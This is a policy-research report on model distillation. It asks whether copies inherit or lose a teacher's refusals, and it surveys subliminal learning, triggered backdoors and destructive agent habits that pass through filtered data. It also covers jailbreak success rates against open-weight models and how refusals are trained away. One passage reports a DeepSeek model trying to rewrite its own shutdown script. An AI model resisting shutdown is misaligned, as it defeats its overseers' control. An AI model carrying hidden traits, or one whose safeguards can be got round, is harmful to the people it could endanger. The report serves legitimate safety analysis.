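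The STAR-1 result for the 1.7B model is probably the clearest evidence that a model can learn from another model's text to refuse dangerous requests. The share of the model's answers that were harmful on StrongREJECT, a test made up of such requests, fell from 36% to 8%, and its reasoning didn't suffer. But it also refused 11% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 1%. DirectRefusal did well on StrongREJECT too, but it refused 62% of the harmless questions.

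Training on SafeChain, a safety dataset, made the 1.7B model slightly less safe and raised a 4B model's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 8% to 41%. Lee and colleagues think that a teacher's examples can conflict with the way a model already reasons, so they have the model write its own. This can't be the whole explanation, since STAR-1's examples also came from a teacher and worked well. The quality of the examples presumably matters as much as who wrote them.

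*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) needs even less data, using only 100 harmful prompts. The method adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state, which makes the model refuse everything, including harmless requests. This altered version then acts as the teacher for the original. To keep the original from refusing everything as well, the training adjusts only the probabilities of the 50 tokens most closely tied to refusing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of successful attacks on seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and general ability didn't fall. For Llama-3-8B, the attack rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. All four models tested were already quite safe, so the method may do less for a copy that has lost most of its refusals.

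SafeSteer and ThinkSafe restore weakened refusals using a model's existing knowledge of harm, so a copier doesn't need help from the teacher or any other outside model. Ordinary fine-tuning can work too. The China Unicom team repaired its R1 copies by fine-tuning them on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples. The copies' rate of harmful answers halved, to 1.6%, and responsible answers rose from 51% to 66%, above the level of the chat models. Coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Given these results, it is difficult to argue that a well-funded company releases an unprotected copy because it lacks the means to protect it.

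### What decides the outcome

Safeguards can transfer to a copied model. The ChatGPT copies learned to abstain, and the STAR-1 model learned to refuse dangerous requests. But training only on harmless answers is likely to weaken refusals, since nearly every model in these experiments that had refusals and trained on such data lost some of them. The results best fit the view that the copier's choices determine whether safeguards carry over, although copiers can't fully predict the effects of those choices. The same harmless data, for example, tripled one model's failures and barely affected another's.

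The more often a starting model refuses, the more refusals it can lose in training and the fewer it can gain from a teacher. Its faults can also carry over into the copy. Unsafe habits survived deliberative alignment, and training on DeepSeek-Chat's explanations made existing faults worse. A copy's answers to harmful requests may therefore come from the teacher, the training on harmless data or the starting model. Budathoki and colleagues came closest to separating these causes, because they tested the actual starting models and trained control versions without the teacher.

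It is uncertain how far these results apply to copies of today's best models. ChatGPT and R1 were near the frontier when researchers used copies of them, but neither is now. The other main models copied were mostly open-weight, many with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most of the copies were as small or smaller. Fable 5, a current model, has classifiers that send many dangerous questions to a weaker model, so its outputs may contain fewer refusals than ChatGPT's did, or refusals that the weaker model wrote. Much of the output that copiers now collect also comes from long software tasks, which seldom include requests that call for a refusal. Both differences suggest that a copy would learn less restraint than the ChatGPT copies did, although larger starting models might retain their refusals better. OpenAI and Anthropic have already distilled their own recent models to measure how much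 ability a copy gains, and they could test the same copies for refusals with little extra work.

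## Whether a copy inherits traits its training data do not show

Deleting every refusal from the collected answers probably keeps the teacher's caution out of the copy as well. This isn't obvious, because a copy can acquire some of its teacher's traits from text unrelated to them, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025 and named subliminal learning. If it worked between different companies' models, a copy might pick up safeguards, or hidden faults, that nobody could find in its training data.

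### A preference passed on through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and separators. They trained the copy, which began as the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. To test its preference, they asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

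The effect can be large. In one version of the experiment, which used wolves instead of cats, the share of answers naming the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen copy trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and reasoning traces. They found that copies trained on harmless-looking text from a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful or untruthful answers, became misaligned too.

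Control copies, which train on numbers the same model wrote without the instruction, don't acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers among the teacher's answers, which removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The order of the numbers therefore mattered in that model, not just which numbers the teacher chose. But when Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at matching frequencies, small models from the Pythia family still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference.

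The effect is also fragile. Nief's copy named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) as the training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. The effect appeared with LoRA, which freezes a model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones, but disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found the same in three models, although Tang's team got the effect with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

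### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for the effect, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related result. Suppose the teacher and the copy start from the same weights θ₀, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For any prompt, let J be the matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each weight.

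1. The teacher's outputs on that prompt now differ from the copy's by about Jδ.
2. The copy trains to reduce the squared difference. One small step of size ε changes its weights by εJᵀJδ.
3. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way: δ · εJᵀJδ = ε‖Jδ‖². This is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative.

The copy's step therefore points partly in the direction of the teacher's change or at right angles to it, but never away from it. If δ was itself one small training step on some task, then, to the same approximation, the copy's step can't increase its error on that task, even if the prompt is unrelated to the task.

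In an invented example with two weights, training raises the teacher's first weight by 0.3 and lowers its second by 0.1. On an unrelated prompt, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Training the copy to match that output changes its weights in proportion to 0.1 and 0.2. The copy's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two models' weight changes is 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is still positive.

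If the copy starts from a different model, most of the difference between the two models' outputs is unrelated to the teacher's trait, and the copy's J also differs. The product is then no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative.

The guarantee is weak even when the teacher and the copy start from the same weights. It covers one small training step, while real training takes thousands, and it allows for a step that doesn't help at all. But the effect does appear in practice. In the standard demonstration, a teacher network learns to read handwritten digits. The copy is trained on images of random noise, where it learns only to match some extra teacher outputs that have no assigned meaning, yet it recognises digits much better than chance. Li and colleagues found that this happened only when the two networks started from the same weights.

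Blank and colleagues offer a more concrete explanation for language models. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, even when it is writing about something else. When it writes a list of numbers, this shift slightly changes which numbers it picks. Training the same model on those numbers produces a similar shift, so it comes to love cats too. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher model as it wrote, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Another model represents cats differently, so its cat direction affects number lists differently. Pushing OLMo-3 towards a trait made it worse, on average, at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

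### Copies built on a different starting model

Most tests in which the copy and the original started from different models have found little or no transfer through unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues could not pass a preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same million sequences that had worked well on Qwen, it named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

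Abilities have also failed to transfer from one kind of model to another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and then had it answer unrelated instructions. They trained another copy of the original Qwen model on 11,000 of those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% in the best set-up. Nvidia's Nemotron, trained on a Qwen teacher's answers, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since training it directly on letter counting brought its accuracy to 80.9%.

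Anthropic claims that copies gain dangerous abilities from answers about other subjects. Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain this if the copy and the teacher have different starting models, so the gain would have to come from general reasoning, as Anthropic argues. But if Anthropic's test copies shared a starting model with the teacher, the results could overstate what an outsider would gain.

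Tang and colleagues found the main exceptions in small models, where preferences passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though usually much more weakly. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% of the copies trained on numbers had a stronger preference than any control copy, and the median gain among those copies was 2.5 percentage points. When Pythia copies shared their teacher's starting model, the corresponding figures were 97% and 35.3 points.

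Transfer was more reliable when the copy wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But those probabilities included the ones for animal names, so the trait wasn't fully hidden. In a related test of transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one, leaving out the animal names removed almost all of the effect.

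*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites experiments in which influence passed between model families through natural language. Prose can contain hints of a preference that a filter misses, so these experiments may involve something closer to ordinary learning than the experiments with numbers do.

Some copiers have the teacher model grade the student's answers instead of writing answers itself. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass to the student through a judge model's scores alone, but detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student. If DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, as Anthropic alleges, its model probably didn't acquire Claude's caution that way.

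Data quantity is less of an obstacle. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. Anthropic reports millions of exchanges for some Chinese companies.

### Weakened refusals and unsafe habits

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (June 2026), König, Kazmi and colleagues measured how transfer grows as a teacher's safeguards get weaker. They weakened the refusals of two chat models by subtracting the direction associated with refusing from the models' internal numbers, at several strengths. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained a copy, starting from the original model, on those answers. They trained a control copy on the original model's answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that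 drew an unsafe response, as judged by GPT-4.1. It omits the mildest setting, which barely changed the teachers.

| Strength of weakening | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 copy | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

To measure how much of the teacher's damage the copy took on, the researchers divided the copy's rise over the control copy by the teacher's rise over its original. For Qwen at the strongest setting, the ratio was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. For Llama it reached only 0.32, and it stayed near zero until the teacher was answering almost everything.

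The control copies show that training on harmless answers wasn't enough to cause this. But the team didn't test whether disturbing the teacher equally strongly in a random direction would do similar harm. The training data were ordinary prose from an unusually compliant model, so the trait may have been partly visible in them. Each copy also started from the same model as its teacher.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (April 2026), Dang, Xie and Younis found that unsafe habits can also pass between AI agents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 tasks that didn't call for deletion. A filter removed every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool. They trained the copy on the remaining plans, then tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing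 with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or choose a milder action such as archiving.

The copy chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. The 100% that Nexairi Mentis reported for this study probably comes from an earlier version, which had only 20 test tasks and showed larger effects.

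Part of the rise did not come from the teacher's habit. A control copy, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, and a copy of a teacher trained on random tasks did so in 16.4%. The training plans were short and went straight to an action, which seems to have taught all the copies to act without investigating first. In a second setting, the agents could investigate before acting, and their actions had real effects in a simulated system. There the copy of the destructive teacher chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of trials and the format-matched control in 4.9%, a difference of 20.0 points. This difference is the better measure of what passed from the teacher, because it removes most of the effect of the format.

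Another AI model checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction and removed one of 1,200, but the habit still passed to the copy. The earlier filter had removed 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the selection of tasks that remained may have helped transmit the habit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed in larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

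Dang and colleagues also tried Qwen as the starting model for a copy of the Llama teacher. The copy chose destruction first 9.3 points more often than untrained Qwen did, but in one of the three training runs it did so less often. The increase is also smaller than the 15.2 points that training on random tasks produced in Llama, so it may not reflect the teacher's habit. But in a test with only 20 shell-command tasks, a Qwen copy used a Llama teacher's preferred command in 45% of them, up from none.

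### Abilities and triggered refusals

Some traits pass to copies more readily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) compared two kinds of hidden trait. Some teachers had trained on science questions from GPQA or ARC-Challenge, an easier test. Others had a planted backdoor that made them refuse any request, but only when the prompt contained a trigger. The copies trained on either number sequences or answers to general questions, and learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities. The table gives the average change across four copies, in percentage points.

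| What the copy learned from | GPQA score | ARC-Challenge score | Refusals when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text only | +3.2 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Numbers, probabilities | +1.9 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| General answers, text only | +4.8 | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| General answers, probabilities | +4.8 | +2.5 | +56.8 |

The teachers refused at least 99% of the triggered prompts used for the last column, but copies trained on text inherited almost none of this behavior. One copy trained with the teacher's probabilities for general answers refused 85.5%. The researchers' explanation is that training on a benchmark changes a teacher's outputs almost everywhere, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present, so text sampled without the trigger contains little trace of the backdoor. Similarly, Dang and colleagues found that copies did not inherit the deletion behavior of a teacher that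 deleted things only after a trigger phrase.

The evidence that benchmark ability passes through numbers is weaker than the averages suggest. One small Qwen copy's GPQA score rose 3.5 points with a benchmark-trained teacher and 2.0 points with a teacher that had no benchmark training, so only 1.5 points, or about three questions, came from the benchmark training. On ARC-Challenge, the same copy beat its control by 8.9 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But that copy was smaller than its teacher and so had different starting weights, which fits poorly with the usual rule that transfer requires the same starting weights. The two Gemma copies gained almost nothing on that test. Most of the results come from one training run each.

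Text alone can carry a backdoor if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a copy, built from the same starting model, on 4.5 million number sequences the teacher had generated. At best, the copy answered in French for 17.0% of prompts with a woman's name, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. Mansurov's copies had only 3,000 examples, and the backdoor tests used full fine-tuning, under which others have found weak transfer or none. Mansurov's result therefore shows that triggered refusals are hard to pass on through text, but doesn't rule it out.

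Probabilities also helped transfer a harder skill. Dubiński's team trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task no model could have seen in pretraining. The predictions of a copy trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher, while those of a copy trained on the text alone explained none.

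### Whether good traits can pass too

The mathematics is the same for good and bad traits, so caution should be able to pass to a copy just as a fondness for wolves can. The closest test is in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), which found that learning from an aligned teacher restored good behaviour in models that harmful training had misaligned. But these models had been aligned before the harmful training, and almost any small set of aligned examples also repaired them. The result therefore does not show that a teacher can give a model a good trait it never had.

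In another of Dang's experiments, the teacher preferred reversible actions. Its copy chose them in 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model. But the filter had removed only destructive words, so the copy may just have imitated reversible actions that remained in the plans.

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test. It would take a model with no refusal training, teach one version of it to refuse dangerous requests, and train another version on number lists that the first one wrote. The backdoor results suggest that little of this refusal behavior would transfer. Like a backdoor, an ordinary refusal appears only under a specific condition, when a request looks harmful, so a well-trained teacher should answer harmless prompts much as any other model would. König's teachers were different because the researchers had shifted their internal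 numbers on every prompt. A constant willingness to comply may therefore leave more trace in harmless answers than an occasional refusal does.

A more basic obstacle for an outside copier is that its model starts from different weights than Claude did. This applies to a company that trains its own model, or a Qwen or Llama model, on Claude's answers, and such a company normally gets only text. Its copy is therefore unlikely to learn Claude's refusals from answers that contain none. The different starting weights also make the copy less likely to inherit a hidden fault.

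The risk is greater when the teacher and the copy are built from the same model. This can happen within one company, or when two developers start from the same open-weight model. A fault in the teacher could then reach the copy through data that pass every filter, so the developer would need to test the copy's behavior as well as inspect its training data.

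## How much the missing safeguards add to misuse

A copied model that never refuses requests does little harm if it can't provide dangerous information. It also adds little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable model. Copying increases misuse only if four conditions are met.

1. The copy gains ability in a hazardous field, such as hacking or virology.
2. It lacks safeguards in that field.
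3. People who would misuse it can get it.
4. They could not have got as much help elsewhere.

All four are matters of degree, and the last three depend on who the user is. Let u(m, a) stand for the harmful work that person a can actually get out of model m, once its refusals, filters and account checks have had their effect. What a copy adds for that person is then

u(copy, a) − max u(m, a)

where the maximum covers every other model the person could use. If the result is negative, the copy adds nothing.

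In a hypothetical example, a commercial model would score 60 on a hacking test without its safeguards, but with them a criminal can get only 15 points' worth of help from it. The best open-weight model scores 25, and a new copy of the commercial model scores 35. The copy adds 10 points for the criminal, who could already use the open-weight model. Comparing the copy with the protected model would overstate the gain as 20 points. A government agency whose own tools already score 40 gains nothing.

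### Whether a refusing teacher passes on dangerous ability

A teacher model that refuses to explain an attack usually still has the knowledge to carry it out, whereas the most reassuring experiment used teachers that had unlearned a skill. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained new models, with random starting weights, to imitate these teachers. The new models learned the wanted behaviour but not the unlearned skill. A few steps of further training normally bring an unlearned skill back, but the unlearning held up much better in the new models.

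A company copying a model starts from an existing one, which may already contain the dangerous knowledge. The same experiments suggest that imitating a clean model doesn't remove it. When the researchers trained an existing model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, a little further training restored the skill. The models that companies want to copy also still have dangerous skills. Fable 5's classifiers and GPT-6 Astra's refusals withhold hacking skill without removing it, and both models' harmless answers come from the same weights as that skill.

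In software, harmful work takes mostly the same skills as harmless work. Someone who can work out why a browser crashes can repair the flaw or exploit it, which may be why OpenAI's copies did fairly well on a test of attack skills after learning from defensive work. A developer couldn't remove the shared skill from its model without making the model a worse programming assistant.

Biology and chemistry depend more on particular facts, which a teacher model can withhold by refusing to answer. But Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that training on a safeguarded model's harmless answers recovered about 40% of the gap in ability in one hazardous field.

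Released models offer a rougher check. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released with open weights in June 2026. The table gives percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI tested the American models with their filters switched off.

| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
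|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

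GLM-5.2's hacking ability seems to come with its general software ability, wherever it got that from. If American models' refusals had kept hacking skill out of GLM-5.2, it should be much worse at hacking than at other difficult software work, but the results don't clearly show that. Its score was 56% of Opus 4.8's on ExploitBench and 81% on the hacking puzzles, compared with 69% on PortBench, where no teacher model would refuse to help.

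Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench gives credit for each stage between crashing a program and taking it over. Kimi K3 earned credit for the earlier stages but never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the best American models managed in 20 of 41 tasks on average. In the headline of *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the gap. A copy that had learned from permitted debugging work but never from finished exploits might well show this pattern, but so might any model that is somewhat weaker overall, since the last stage is also the hardest.

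In OpenAI's November experiment, the copy trained on summaries scored slightly above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and the copy trained on full traces scored above Kimi K3 and just below Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough because the testers used different set-ups, but it suggests that a good copy could be about as useful to an attacker as the best open-weight models of last summer.

### Safety tests of released models

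Recent Chinese models mostly refuse blunt requests for harmful help. Getting round those refusals is another matter.

DeepSeek's models have had the most testing. In 2025 CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a form of words meant to get past a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research group FAR.AI. It refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. But three kinds of attack on its safeguards, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of effort, succeeded at least 98% of the time in every field. One of them had already circulated publicly for the previous DeepSeek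 model. Under attack, V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the answers it gave were useful.

GLM-5.2 held up better against jailbreaks. When CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, it refused most of them, with or without a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working exploit without mentioning a victim. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network either. Defenders also need exploits to test their own systems, but a developer can't check who is using a downloaded model, so it has to either allow these requests for everyone or block them for everyone.

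GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether it answered and how fully, so a detailed wrong answer would count against it as much as a detailed right one.

There is less evidence on Qwen and MiniMax. The testing company Holistic AI found that role-play jailbreaks worked on Qwen and Kimi models in more than 70% of attempts, while MiniMax M2 resisted jailbreaks even better than the GPT model in the same test. The MiniMax result counts against treating weak safeguards as a sign of copying, because MiniMax had by far the most exchanges with Claude of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February.

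The comparison with American models also mixes the effect of filters with the effect of training a model to refuse. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, filters included, and ran the downloaded Chinese weights without filters, as a person hosting the model privately would. That is the right comparison for someone worried about misuse, but it is weak evidence of how well the Chinese developers trained their models to refuse, and weaker evidence of where the training data came from. Filters can make a large difference to how the same model behaves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them.

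Models that weren't copied from another model can also be easy to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025 and could get past the safeguards of all of them, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Making refusals hold up under attack takes money and repeated testing, and developers who don't copy other models can skip that work too.

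### Open weights make refusals optional

Anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can train out its refusals, as Yong and colleagues did with Kimi K2.5. OpenAI did the same to its own model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a short stage of extra training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. People who can't do this training can often download a model that has already had it, since "uncensored" versions of many open models are public.

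Whether refusals survive copying matters less for a published model than the attention it gets suggests, because a determined attacker can easily remove even excellent refusals. If copying made the model better at hacking, however, the copier cannot undo that after publishing it. Distillation may therefore increase misuse more by making open models more capable than by removing their refusals.

A copier who keeps the weights private can still guard the model against misuse, but has to make the effort. FAR.AI ran all its attacks through DeepSeek's official API, which DeepSeek controls, and an attack known from the previous model still worked.

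AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the risk from publishing the weights of highly capable models as persistent and irreversible. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so no one now controls the model that the two governments tested in July.

A model that is free to download still costs money to run. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors, which few individuals own but anyone with a credit card can rent. Buying access from the developer is cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of AISI's long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far in the simulation. The price advantage of the Chinese models may be recent, because in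 2025 NIST found that one American model achieved similar performance to DeepSeek's for 35% less on average.

### Measuring what a model adds

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, published in August 2025, is still a good template for testing whether a release gives attackers anything new. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this measures only the released model, which a serious attacker would change first. They removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

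One biology test shows why the extra training was necessary. The released model scored zero because it refused the questions, while the altered model beat the human experts.

The team then compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models that people could already use: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one biology test, slightly ahead of R1-0528 on another, indistinguishable from all three on a third, and clearly ahead on a fourth. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. It did a little worse overall than a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability of open models, and released it.

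The researchers gave none of the rival open models the same extra training. The rivals were therefore capable of more than their scores show, and gpt-oss probably added less than the comparison suggests. OpenAI was also judging a release that it wanted to make, but skipping the rivals' training made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which a company trying to make its model look safe would probably have avoided.

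The same study weakens the case for filtering pretraining data, a safeguard that copying can't remove. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Once neither model refused, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which hadn't had the same reduction. Halving the data evidently leaves most of the ability in place. More selective filtering may work better. In October 2026 AISI found it effective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable after fine-tuning.

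When Kimi K3 came out, the strongest open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher on ExploitBench. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. These differences are a fair first estimate of what publishing Kimi K3 added, although the testers didn't train either model for attack.

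Tests of Moonshot's model don't show what copying added, because nobody can compare it with the model Moonshot would have built without copying. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from a particular campaign is hard to measure from outside.

Comparing each release with the last can miss a large overall gain in ability, because small gains add up. Five releases that each added 8 points to the best open ExploitBench score would take it from GLM-5.2's level past Mythos Preview's, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. CNAS argued in June 2026 for judging Chinese models by what they can do, and not only by how far they trail American ones. DeepSeek, which has been accused of copying, made the relative comparison part of its release decisions in a new policy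 published on 3 December. It will measure each candidate against the strongest open model and the leading closed models, a test much like OpenAI's and with the same weakness. It will approve models for online use and for publication separately.

### The ability at stake

The open models are following frontier models, which have improved very quickly this year. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The company is small and poorly defended, and AISI planted a route through it.

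AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start, so a well-run company would be a harder target. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the tests show roughly the capability an attacker would have if a model as capable as Astra were available without them.

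How soon that might happen depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The lag was greater on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, though AISI gave the simulated attacks less weight because it had fewer of them. The newsletter Import AI (2026) took the difference as a sign that open models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones. Models trained by imitation would be expected to show the same weakness.

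A few days later Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did it. The best closed models complete it in six or seven of ten. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if open models took 4 to 7 months to match it, they would do so between January and April 2027. AISI declined to predict that open models would keep up with this year's jumps, and Kimi K3 did not finish a single exploit, which is a reason to expect them to take longer.

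Copying may be part of why the lag has shrunk, but AISI's figures would look the same if the Chinese developers had improved their own training instead. Whatever the cause, a shorter lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models less time to find and repair flaws first.

### Who gains from an unprotected copy

Refusals hinder states the least. A state's engineers can remove them from any published model, and a government may be able to ask a domestic developer for a version without them. Copying gives a state ability and independence from a foreign company that could watch its requests or cut it off. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that the military wants these models, but not that the systems do anything a refusal would have prevented. States with skilled hackers probably gain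 mostly cheaper labour, while states without them could gain much more.

Criminal activity is a place to look for real-world effects, and the evidence there changed during the autumn. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's explanation, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), is that attackers are combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

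That phrase supports the third condition, since criminals evidently get hold of open models. It also casts some doubt on the fourth, because an attacker without an open model can turn to the resellers for unauthorised access to commercial services, though this is perhaps more expensive and less reliable. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. So far, the tools seem to have added speed and volume. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts the same of AI generally. An open model that could do what Astra did to Zero Energy would give most criminals a new capability, because few can break into a well-secured network by themselves.

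Refusals matter more against a lone individual, because someone with little money or training is the most likely to give up when a model refuses. The greatest concern is biology, so OpenAI classifies a model as high risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. AISI reports that leading models had already far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology by late 2025.

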